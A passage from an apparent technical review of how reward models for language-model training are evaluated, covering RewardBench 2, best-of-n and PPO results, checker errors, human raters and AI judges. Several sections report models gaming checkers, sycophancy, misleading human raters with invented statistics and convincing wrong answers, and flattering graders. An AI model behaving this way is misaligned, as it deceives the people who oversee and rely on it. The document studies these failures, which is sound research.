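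These experiments also give some support for using golden models. According to the project page for *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning*, the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues found in golden scores also appears in the share of correct answers, so it isn't just caused by using one reward model to judge another. In the follow-up, the researchers repeated their comparison of test designs with a Skywork reward model as the golden model, and the results stayed close to those from the answer key (87% of variance explained instead of 94% for the one-against-nine design). But they had chosen that model because it picked the most correct answers in best-of-64, which accounts for some of the agreement.

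### The six domains of RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik et al., June 2025, later revised) goes beyond mathematics, with 1,865 prompts in six domains. In five of them, the reward model must score the one correct response above three incorrect ones, so random scoring gives 25% accuracy.

| Domain | Prompts | What makes a response correct | How the researchers established it |
|---|---|---|---|
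| Factuality | 475 | No factual errors | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Obeys a constraint, such as a banned letter | A program, then a manual check |
| Math | 183 | Right answer | Majority answer among models, then a manual check |
| Safety | 450 | Refuses or complies as appropriate | GPT-4o with rubrics, then a manual check |
| Focus | 495 | Answers the prompt given | The wrong responses answer an altered prompt |
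| Ties | 102 | Any of several right answers | Manual check |

About 70% of the prompts come from people's conversations with chatbots and had not been published. The researchers also checked for overlap with twenty common tests of language models. A benchmark that shares prompts with the tests it is supposed to predict could correlate with them for that reason alone.

A program checks correctness for only 160 of the prompts, and it can assess only part of a reply's quality. It can check whether a reply avoids the letter "u", but not whether a poor reply that follows this rule is better than an excellent one that breaks it. Malik and colleagues therefore took all four replies to each of these prompts from the same language model, to keep their general quality similar. They also dropped constraints that ruined the writing, such as starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet.

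The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 has prompts with several right answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every right answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the scores of right and wrong answers must be larger than the spread among the scores of the right ones. The benchmark's overall score is the unweighted average of its six domain scores. Reward models score about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original RewardBench.

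### Best-of-16 with 113 reward models

To test whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well a reward model picks responses, Malik and colleagues had an open language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, write 16 responses to each prompt in seven tests. For each of 113 reward models, they took the response it scored highest as the answer. The reward models' average results across the tests had a Pearson correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, so a linear fit accounts for about 76% of the variance in those averages.

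Six of the seven tests cover mathematics, code, precise instructions, factual questions and reasoning puzzles, which a program can mark. The seventh, AlpacaEval 2, uses open-ended requests marked by an AI judge, so a seventh of the average isn't checkable. Scores in the benchmark's mathematics domain correlated especially well with results in mathematics and code. The Focus and Ties domains had lower correlations, and the researchers point out that none of the seven tests directly measures the skills those domains test.

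The correlation depends heavily on which language model generates the responses. Malik and colleagues also tried stronger models to generate the 16 responses, but so many of the responses were correct that the choice among them made little difference, and even the seven tests stopped correlating with one another. Using a weaker model was reasonable, because selection can only be tested when some responses are correct and others are not. A developer whose policy already solves most of the problems should expect a correlation well below 0.87.

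### Why the same benchmark fails to predict PPO

The PPO experiment used 17 of the reward models and started every run from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The 17 included the eight strong reward models whose policies all scored about 60. A ninth scored only 49.8 on the benchmark, but its policy was just as good (60.2). Below that benchmark score, lower scores did go with worse policies. Three reward models that the researchers had deliberately trained on flipped labels scored 41.4, 22.1 and 6.1 on the benchmark, and their policies reached 56.4, 54.2 and 38.0.

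The reward models with the highest benchmark scores did surprisingly badly. They were built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which has the same base model as Tulu 3 8B SFT but different later training. Malik and colleagues attribute the poor results to this difference in lineage. Six of the 17 reward models can be compared fairly cleanly, because they differ in lineage and preference data but were all trained at the same learning rate for a single pass through the data.

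| Reward model built on | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT (two models) | Tulu | 58.9, 60.0 | 53.0, 53.6 | 60.3, 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.5 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu and Skywork | 68.0 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct (two models) | Tulu and Skywork | 72.6, 72.1 | 56.4, 55.7 | 54.5, 55.8 |

With either set of preference data, moving to the Llama model raised the benchmark score and the best-of-16 result but lowered the PPO result by 3 to 6 points. The gap remained when the researchers changed the strength of the KL penalty. Still, the evidence for a lineage effect comes from only three reward models, which share one base, and from one initial policy. If lineage is the cause, the Llama-based reward models should do better than the Tulu-based ones when the policy is also a Llama Instruct model, but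 the experiment included no such runs.

Mismatched prompts also lowered performance. Two reward models had the right lineage but were trained only on the Skywork data, while the PPO prompts came from the Tulu data. The policies trained with these reward models scored 57.0 and 58.5.

The published scores also show how much a correlation depends on which reward models a study includes. Across all 17 reward models, the benchmark has a correlation of 0.91 with best-of-16 and 0.72 with PPO. Without the three deliberately damaged models, the correlations fall to 0.65 and −0.72. Among the remaining models, the ones a developer might seriously consider, a higher benchmark score tended to go with a worse PPO result, mostly because the Llama-based models had the highest scores. Malik and colleagues found the same pattern with several other benchmarks.

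Best-of-n closely resembles the benchmark because in both, the reward model picks one response from a fixed set, and the margin between the top score and the others doesn't matter. PPO also uses the size of the differences between scores, which accuracy measures poorly, and it can move the policy away from the kinds of response that the benchmark tested.

It is less clear why lineage should matter. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own base model. This preference would hardly affect best-of-16, since all 16 responses come from the same policy. Under PPO, a Llama-based reward model might reward the policy for drifting towards Llama's style, but the experiment doesn't test that explanation.

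Some of the levelling-off at about 60 may come from reporting each reward model's best training checkpoint over a range of settings. This hides any later decline and gives a poor reward model several chances to produce one good policy.

### When the checker is wrong

Checkers make two kinds of error. Let $\rho^-$ be the share of correct responses that a checker rejects and $\rho^+$ the share of wrong responses that it accepts. If the errors are otherwise random, a policy whose true share of correct answers is $J$ gets a measured share of

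$$\tilde{J} = \rho^+ + (1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-)\,J$$

which follows from the error model that Gupta and Joshi use. A checker that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts no wrong ones would turn 70% and 60% into 63% and 54%. The difference shrinks, but the order of the policies stays the same as long as the two error rates add up to less than 1.

Real checker errors often depend on how a response is written. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives the example of a probability problem whose answer key is 448/15625. The checker rejected the model's answer of 0.028672, which is exactly equal. Suppose one policy is right 70% of the time but usually writes decimals, and loses a fifth of its correct answers to this kind of error. Its measured accuracy is 56%. A policy that is right 60% of the time and writes fractions still has a measured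 accuracy of 60%, so it appears to be better.

On 500 items from a mathematics test, the rule-based checker in that paper wrongly rejected 52 responses and wrongly accepted none. A language model used as a checker wrongly rejected 81 and wrongly accepted 168, including a response that ended in empty answer boxes. Replacing rules with a language model can therefore introduce wrong acceptances, which are a worse kind of error than wrong rejections.

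Many false rejections have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tests checkers on rewritten versions of the reference answer that are mathematically identical to it, so every rejection is an error. Most of the errors came from a trailing full stop or a line break. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of such rewrites. *TinyV* (2025) finds that false rejections in real training data come mainly from differences in language, as when the answer key or the model's answer contains words as well as numbers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) reports that units also cause false rejections, because a rule-based checker doesn't match "3 hours" to the same duration written another way. Malik and colleagues had enough trouble extracting answers that they checked every mathematics item by hand and left one test, DROP, out of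 their PPO average.

Unit tests tend to err in the other direction, since a program can pass every test and still be wrong. Gupta and Joshi report that when researchers expanded the tests in HumanEval, a set of programming problems, by a factor of 80, measured success rates fell by up to 19.3% to 28.9%. RewardBench 2 uses the expanded version. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, where the task is to repair real software, an automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but passed the tests. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. In another programming set, researchers inspected programs that passed the original tests but failed the extended ones, and only about half were wrong.

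Collecting more responses won't necessarily average these errors away. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight responses to the same problem, although problem difficulty may explain part of the correlation. A study should probably spend its budget on more problems and have people inspect a sample of the checker's verdicts for each policy.

A policy trained against a reward model never receives the checker's verdicts, so it can't directly learn to exploit them. The policy in NDR's denominator can, because it is trained on those verdicts. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, the checker wrongly accepted responses containing the word "python". A policy trained against it was right 0.6% of the time, compared with 85.6% for a policy trained with a clean checker. An NDR computed with such a denominator would be meaningless.

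### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A student can simplify 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the two sixes. The method is invalid, but the answer is right, so a checker that uses an answer key gives it full marks. Gupta and Joshi point out that whether giving full marks is an error depends on what the designer meant to reward. If the aim was sound reasoning, the checker has accepted a wrong response.

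In one benchmark, a language model must work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only the labels that the answer assigns to those examples. Models trained with RLVR learned to list the labels one by one without finding a rule, and one model did so on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Even a formal proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. If someone mistranslated the original problem into that statement, a valid proof may solve the wrong problem.

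An answer key can understate the quality of reward models that take reasoning into account. Suppose one response reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by crossing out the sixes, and another uses a sound method but makes an arithmetic error in the last line. A reward model that prefers the second response is marked wrong, even though a teacher might well prefer it too. This bias will be largest on problems where guesses and shortcuts often succeed.

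### From correct answers to preferred ones

Checking responses against an answer key gives every correct response the same score, but people prefer some correct responses to others, for example because the explanation is clearer or the tone is better. Some tasks, such as writing a letter of condolence, have no answer key. Using checkable tasks to choose a reward model for general chat assumes that a model that recognizes correct answers will also recognize the responses people like.

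One reason to doubt that a reward model's accuracy on checkable tasks carries over to other tasks is that recognizing correct mathematics may mostly require being good at mathematics. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.83, across eight open language models, between their ability to solve mathematics problems and their scores on RewardMATH. This is not evidence that models that are better at mathematics would also be better at judging a condolence letter.

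There is some evidence that reward models that score well on correctness also agree better with people. LMArena's *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges* reports that, among its tests of correctness, mathematics was the best single domain for predicting how people would rate the models trained with each reward model. Malik and colleagues also ran their 17 PPO reward models on that benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, and found a correlation of 0.93 between scores on its correctness and human-preference parts. In their published scores, the correlation is only 0.63 without the three deliberately damaged models. Correctness tests are therefore good at exposing a broken reward model, but much less reliable for predicting which of several decent ones agrees best with people.

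Kim and colleagues also tried their test design outside mathematics, using nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. In code, where unit tests checked the answers, their benchmark predicted the results better than RewardBench or RM-Bench, another public benchmark. In safety, GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response refused or complied. Their benchmark's rank correlation with the results was above 0.6, but the linear fit was not significant, and RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the results. The researchers attribute the unstable results to the AI judge. With only nine reward models, it is hard to tell whether the judge was unreliable or the test design works less well outside mathematics.

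## Asking people to compare the trained policies

Open-ended requests, such as one for a letter of condolence, have no answer key, but people can say which of two responses they prefer. Researchers can therefore validate a predictor for open-ended chat by training a policy against each reward model and asking people to compare the policies. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did this with nine reward models. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), contains 16,038 human comparisons and 2,555 prompts with checkable answers. They computed many candidate predictors on it to find which best predicted how people ranked the policies.

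The human comparisons in the benchmark and the votes on the trained policies both come from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous language models and vote for the better answer.

### Nine reward models, nine policies

Frick and colleagues picked popular general-purpose reward models with high scores on RewardBench, expecting these to be the hardest to tell apart. They took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena and 1,000 from tests of knowledge and mathematics. The initial policy, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, generated 16 responses to each prompt, 128,000 in all. Each reward model scored every response. For each prompt, the response it scored highest became the "chosen" response, and a response from a randomly drawn rank became the "rejected" one. Frick and colleagues used the same drawn rank for all nine reward models.

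This gave every reward model its own set of 8,000 pairs, and the researchers trained one copy of Llama on each set by Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). DPO needs no reward scores during training. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, $\pi \propto \pi_0\, e^{r/\tau}$. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

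where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley-Terry formula $c(x)$ cancels, so one can fit the policy directly to the pairs by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\tau \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_w \mid x)} - \tau \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

Here $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one. Training raises the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's above its starting value. Frick and colleagues used $\tau = 0.1$.

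They then put the nine policies on Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with three unmodified Llama models. About 6,120 visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which models they were comparing. A Bradley-Terry model was fitted to the votes to produce Arena Scores, which use the same scale as chess ratings, so a 400-point gap means ten-to-one odds in favor of the higher-scoring model. The table shows these scores alongside two of the accuracies that LMArena published.

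| Reward model | Accuracy on hard Arena prompts | Accuracy on MATH problems | Arena Score of the policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 79% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 71% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B | 62.1% | 73% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| OffsetBias-8B | 59.1% | 68% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-8B | 60.6% | 71% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (initial policy) | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
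| Skywork-Llama-8B | 62.4% | 70% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Gemma-27B | 56.6% | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| InternLM2-20B | 61.0% | 70% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-340B | 59.3% | 65% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

Four of the nine reward models produced policies that people liked no better than the initial policy. The largest reward model came last, and the 7B InternLM2 model beat the 20B version. The best policy would beat the initial one in only about 55% of votes. ArmoRM, which Shang and colleagues used as a golden model, gained 11 points, but its interval overlaps the initial policy's.

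### What predicted the votes

Plain accuracy on the human comparisons was the best predictor, and the benchmark reached a Pearson correlation of 0.77 with the human ranking. Accuracy on the checkable problems was a somewhat worse predictor. Correlations with the Arena Scores, calculated from the published scores, are 0.60 for average accuracy over the five checkable tests and 0.75 for MATH alone. Measures of how well a reward model picks among as many as 32 responses were less useful, perhaps because DPO doesn't push the policy far enough for overoptimization to matter. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the votes, but they covered only a narrow range because Frick and colleagues had selected reward models with high RewardBench scores.

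Some predictors that sound sensible failed. One was the rank correlation between two rankings of the 20 language models whose responses appear in the benchmark, one from the reward model and one from human votes. It barely predicted how well the trained policy performed. Skywork-Gemma-27B had the highest rank correlation of the nine reward models on hard prompts (0.95) and the lowest accuracy, and its policy finished near the bottom. The rankings average over thousands of responses, which hides errors on the individual pairs that DPO trains on.

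Frick and colleagues also asked whether a reward model's weakest domain matters more than its average. They sorted the human comparisons into six overlapping categories, such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts, and put the scores in each category on a common scale. They then summarized each reward model by a chosen quantile of its six scores, the lowest being its score in its worst category. For nearly every metric, lower quantiles predicted the votes better, and the figure for accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.80. They suggest that training exploits any domain where the reward model is weak. That would fit PPO, where training can push the policy toward the reward model's mistakes, better than DPO on a fixed set of responses. The pattern is plausible and worth testing again, but the rise in accuracy's figure is tiny for nine policies.

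With only nine policies, the results also depend heavily on a few of them. The two Athene reward models had the highest accuracies on hard prompts and produced the best policies. Without them, the correlation with Arena Score falls from 0.71 to 0.28 for hard-prompt accuracy and from 0.75 to 0.58 for MATH accuracy. Four of the paper's authors had also worked on Athene, so an independent group should repeat the study with other reward models. The researchers also compared dozens of combinations of metric and domain, so the best combination will look more predictive than it is.

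### The price of a human ranking

Suppose one policy really wins 52% of its votes against another. To detect this with 80% probability, using a two-sided test at the 5% level, one needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.52 \times 0.48}}{0.02}\right)^2 \approx 4{,}900$$

votes between the two policies, ignoring ties. If each policy instead faces a common opponent and they win 52% and 50% of the time, each needs about 9,800 votes. (About 9,600 votes would pin down a single win rate to within one percentage point.) Frick and colleagues collected about 190 per pair, which leaves a margin of 7 points either way.

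The Bradley-Terry fit needs fewer votes because it also uses each policy's results against the other policies. In a balanced tournament among $k$ evenly matched policies, this makes each estimated gap as precise as it would be with $k/2$ times as many direct votes. With nine policies, detecting a 52% win rate in any given pair would then take about 1,090 votes per pair, or 39,000 in total. Collecting them at the rate of the 2024 experiment would take nearly three weeks.

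However, more votes would have made the correlations only slightly more reliable. The nine Arena Scores have a standard deviation of about 17 points, and each has a standard error of about 5, so voting noise accounts for less than a tenth of their variance. The small number of policies was a larger limitation, because any correlation computed from nine points has a wide confidence interval. Frick and colleagues stopped at nine because they found the process "exceedingly expensive".

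They also trained only one policy per reward model, so any luck in a training run is attributed to the reward model. The intervals in the table cover only variation in the voting. The experiment also uses only DPO with one initial policy to represent every way of using a reward model. In DPO, the reward model never scores responses written by the trained policy, so the experiment cannot show how a reward model behaves once training has led the policy to write unfamiliar kinds of responses. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model, and Malik and colleagues' PPO results make this a serious concern.

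The results also depend on who votes. Arena visitors bring their own questions, which makes the test realistic, but nobody knows how well they can judge the answers, and half of them voted only once. Hired raters have to be selected. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI selected evaluators partly for their agreement with its researchers, and that roughly half were Filipino or Bangladeshi.

### Raters without a single preference

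The standard account of a vote assumes that it comes from a preference the voter already had. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies cases where a rater could reasonably give more than one answer. An early version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, distinguishes a forced choice, where the rater must pick one option, from a response set, where the rater ticks every option that seems reasonable.

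Forcing raters to choose between two replies can reverse a result. Suppose that 40% of raters find only the short reply acceptable, 20% find only the long one acceptable, and 40% would accept either. The short reply is then acceptable to 80% and the long one to 60%. But if the raters who would accept either pick the long reply 90% of the time because it looks more thorough, the long reply wins the vote by 56% to 44%. Nobody can recover the acceptance rates from the vote without knowing how those raters choose. Chatbot Arena lets visitors declare a tie, which helps if they use the option consistently, but PPE's accuracy figures exclude ties.

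Guerdan and colleagues tested AI judges on 11 rating tasks, using 9 commercial language models. They found that validating judges against forced choices could select a judge that performed 31% worse than the one response sets would have selected. They didn't test reward models, but the problem is in the human labels, and they argue in the early version of their paper that it also casts doubt on Bradley-Terry leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena's.

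In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suspect that some votes express no preference. They draw on decades of survey research, including Philip Converse's finding in the 1960s that when people were asked the same political questions months apart, many of their answers were close to random. In two datasets of ratings of AI responses, Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters. This reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistent raters had only been adding random noise, removing them should have changed the averages much less. The result shows that the answer depends on which raters are kept, but it doesn't show that the remaining raters were right.

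Raters who are each consistent may still interpret the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that no test of consistency will detect this, because each rater gives the same answer every time. They also accept that people probably do have stable preferences when one response is clearly better. Preferences are least stable for close or value-laden comparisons, and policies trained from the same initial model on the same prompts will produce many close ones. A study can check for unstable preferences by showing raters some pairs twice, weeks apart and in a different order. Chatbot Arena can't run this check on its typical visitor, who votes only once.

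### Approval at both ends

Noise and disagreement in the votes make the ranking of policies less certain, but errors that voters share with the reward models can make a bad predictor look good. This can happen because the training data, the accuracy test and the final vote all record human approval.

Suppose one of two reward models has learned that people like to be told they are right. It is more accurate on the held-out votes because the voters have that bias. Its policy flatters people, and visitors to Chatbot Arena vote for it. This would count as a successful prediction, because the more accurate reward model produced the policy that people preferred. If the other policy gave truer answers, the data would not show it. The 0.77 that Frick and colleagues report is therefore a correlation with approval, and it could rise as the voters' shared biases grow stronger.

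There is evidence for these biases. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes an analysis by Sharma and colleagues of Anthropic's preference data. People tended to prefer responses that matched their own beliefs, and optimizing against preference models sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives conditions under which such a bias in the data carries over to the reward and then to the policy. PPE's results hint that voters also favour longer answers. On hard prompts, a dummy model called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably just picks the longer answer, agreed with 59.8% of the votes, a higher share than three of the nine reward models did.

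Researchers can remove biases they can measure, such as those toward length and formatting. When Frick and colleagues refitted the Arena Scores with separate terms for these two, the gap between the best and worst policies shrank only from 44 points to 39, so length and formatting explain little of this particular ranking. Unearned confidence is much harder to measure. Casper and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to hover between the object and the viewer. People watching a flat image couldn't tell the difference, so they approved, and asking more people to watch the same image wouldn't have helped.

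### Raters who were misled

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether ordinary training makes wrong answers more convincing. (This is a different Wen from the one in the NDR study.) They needed tasks where they could measure any gap between approval and correctness, so they chose questions about long passages, with answers that several people had determined without a time limit, and programming problems with an average of 34 unit tests each.

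The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter language models with PPO. For the questions, they used two reward models, one trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and a general one trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too little human data for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest unit tests. They chose this reward because they had observed that their raters mostly checked programs with a few simple tests. In the evaluation, 35 freelancers had 3 minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students had 10 minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the output came from before or after training.

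| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong judgments, before → after | Wrong outputs approved, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena reward model | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. With the task-specific reward model, raters were wrong more often than chance after training. Between 71% and 90% of individual raters got worse, so a few gullible people don't explain the result. The students who judged programs spent slightly longer on those from the trained model. The trained models invented statistics, argued more coherently for wrong answers, and wrote tangled programs that passed the raters' own tests. When the researchers trained on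 correctness itself, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

The set-up favoured deception in some ways. A passage of 5,000 tokens takes perhaps 15 minutes to read, but raters had only three. The programming reward strongly encouraged programs that pass only simple tests, although its correlation with the raters' judgments (0.59) was almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63). The models are also small and old by 2026 standards, so the error rates may not apply to current models. But Chatbot Arena also collects quick votes on long answers, and in this experiment a study that relied on votes would have reported progress in all three cases.

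Later work has also found failures that standard evaluation missed. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), a pre-registered study of open models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, reports that standard evaluation missed the failure under study, and describes the 2024 experiment as the closest earlier result. It also cites a frontier-scale model whose reasoning showed signs of flattering its grader in 27% of episodes, although an automated audit and many standard alignment tests rated the model as well aligned as before the training in question. The second result concerns automated checks, so it doesn't show how often people would be fooled.

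### Experts, time, help and hindsight

Using expert judges could reduce the number of votes a study needs. If experts recognize real differences that casual voters miss, the win rate moves further from 50%, and detecting a 55% win rate takes about 780 votes, compared with 4,900 for 52%. But experts cost more. Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid up to $3 per judged answer and $9 per judged program, so 4,900 judgments would cost up to $14,700 for answers or $44,100 for programs. Their programmers were already experienced, and they didn't vary the raters' skill, so we can't tell from their experiment how much more expertise would have helped.

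More time probably helps when the text contains the evidence raters need. The answer key for the passage questions came from three to five people per question, who could read the whole passage. More time helps less when checking requires knowledge the rater lacks, as with the summaries whose critical errors people missed despite having no time limit.

Raters can also get help, for example from a language model that writes test cases, criticizes the answer or argues the other side. Wen, Zhong and colleagues observe that most studies of such methods hadn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors, which are the kind that matter here. An assistant built from the same language model as the policy might overlook the same errors. Developers can also let an AI judge do most of the rating and correct it with a few careful human labels, but those labels have to be right.

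The remaining option is to wait and judge answers by their outcomes. A voter who approved a program can run it for a month, and someone who liked a piece of travel advice can vote again after the trip. The hidden unit tests in the 2024 experiment were a quick version of this, and they exposed what the raters had missed. But outcomes take time, and many answers can never be clearly tested. Problems may also become clear only after release. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because the model had become so flattering that it was unreliable. A validation study could record outcomes for the minority of prompts that have them, and check whether the policies that won the votes also had better outcomes on those prompts.

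## Using AI judges and correcting them with a few human labels

Ranking nine similar policies precisely could take 39,000 human votes. An AI judge, a language model prompted to compare responses, does the same work for much less money. *JudgeLM* (2023) puts the cost of 100,000 GPT-4 judgments at about $4,000, or 4 cents each, whereas Wen, Zhong and colleagues paid people up to $3 per judged answer.

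In a validation study, the judge reads a prompt with one response from a trained policy and one from the initial policy, then picks the better one. The policy's win rate over many prompts is used in place of its win rate among human voters. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also describes a judge that scores one response at a time. This avoids comparing every pair of policies (36 pairs for nine policies), but single scores can miss small differences and may shift when the developer changes the judge model. Verdicts can also depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as paraphrasing, formatting and the order of the responses (*Relative Bias*, 2025).

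### When the judge and the reward model share a bias

AI judges tend to prefer long answers, lists and their own writing, according to research cited in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024). Reward models can have the same biases, sometimes because both learned from the same source. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that developers now use judges' verdicts to train reward models and filter training data. A developer could train a reward model on GPT-4's preferences, measure its accuracy on comparisons that GPT-4 labelled, and then have GPT-4 grade the resulting policy.

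For each reward model in a study, let $P$ be the predictor (such as test accuracy), $H$ the policy's win rate among people and $J$ its win rate according to the judge. Then across reward models

$$\mathrm{Cov}(P, J) = \mathrm{Cov}(P, H) + \mathrm{Cov}(P, J - H)$$

The last term is the part of the predictor's apparent success that comes from the judge's bias. If the judge overrates every policy by the same amount, the term is zero. A judge's bias towards its own model family may therefore do little harm when every policy starts from the same model, unless some reward models push their policies further towards the judge's style than others do.

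The term can be large when the predictor and the judge reward the same fault. Suppose that $P = a + \ell$ and $J = H + \ell$, where $\ell$ is the advantage that a reward model and its policy get because the predictor and the judge both favor long answers. If $a$, $H$ and $\ell$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the predictor has a correlation of 0.5 with the judge's win rates and 0 with the human ones. Random errors by the judge would weaken the correlation, so a study can look more successful with a biased judge than with one that makes only random errors.

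### Why good overall agreement can hide poor choices

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels over a large collection of responses. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) shows how this check can mislead. In its experiment, GPT-5 scored four Llama responses to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale from 0 to 100. The scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference labels, but using them to pick the best of the four responses achieved only 21.0% of the possible improvement over random choice. Landesberg calls this percentage recovery. It is the best-of-n version of NDR, with the judge in place of the reward model. The judge found the best response 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random pick.

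The overall correlation is higher mainly because some prompts get better responses than others. An easy question may get four good answers and an impossible one four bad answers, and a judge that notices this will agree with the labels without being able to choose among the four. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the labels. Within prompts, the correlation was only 0.27. Its contribution to the overall figure is

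$$0.27 \times \sqrt{0.26 \times 0.19} \approx 0.06$$

so agreement about prompts accounts for the other 0.41.

Ties made the choices worse. The judge used only about 20 different scores, and two responses to the same prompt got the same score 67% of the time. Landesberg gives an example with responses worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. If the judge gives all four the same score, the choice is random, and the expected value falls from 0.90 to about 0.74.

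Easy comparisons can also hide the problem. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful response to each prompt, the overall correlation rose to 0.82 and recovery to 67.2%, though the judge was no better at telling the original four responses apart. He also tested five judges on 500 prompts without the unhelpful responses.

| Judge | Correlation, all responses | Correlation within prompts | Recovery |
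|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

These figures probably don't measure agreement with people. Landesberg describes the reference labels only as scores stored by an earlier evaluation pipeline. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), a related study of Chatbot Arena prompts, used GPT-5 to produce its trusted labels. If the stored scores also came from a GPT model, part of GPT-5.2's lead may come from its relationship to that model. The evidence from 512 mathematics problems in Frick and colleagues' benchmark is better grounded because an answer key supplied the labels. On those problems, the judge's recovery was 30%, with a correlation of 0.38 overall and 0.30 within prompts.

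Asking the judge to compare two responses directly helps in some settings. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison cut ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised recovery from 21.1% to 61.2%, although 500 of the pairs included an obviously bad response. But when Landesberg chose among four responses by having the judge compare every pair, recovery fell from 26.2% with single scores to 12.3% for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests covered only 100 and 40 prompts.

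A judge that is poor at choosing between responses to the same prompt can still rank policies correctly, because random errors average out over thousands of prompts. Landesberg accepts that overall agreement can be a suitable measure for comparing whole models. In a validation study, though, the policies all answer the same prompts, so knowing which prompts are hard doesn't help a judge compare them. A researcher should check the judge on pairs of responses from the policies in the study, where the differences are likely to be small. Even then, averaging won't remove an error that consistently favours one policy.

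### Correcting the judge's average

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) observes that most evaluations either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them by rules of thumb. Prediction-powered inference instead measures the judge's bias on a small sample and subtracts it. Let $s_i$ be 1 if a person prefers the policy's response in comparison $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\tilde{s}_i$ be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The judge rates $N$ comparisons on its own, and the judge and people both rate another $n$. As Dorner and colleagues present it, the estimate of the human win rate is

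$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tilde{s}_i \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (s_j - \tilde{s}_j)$$

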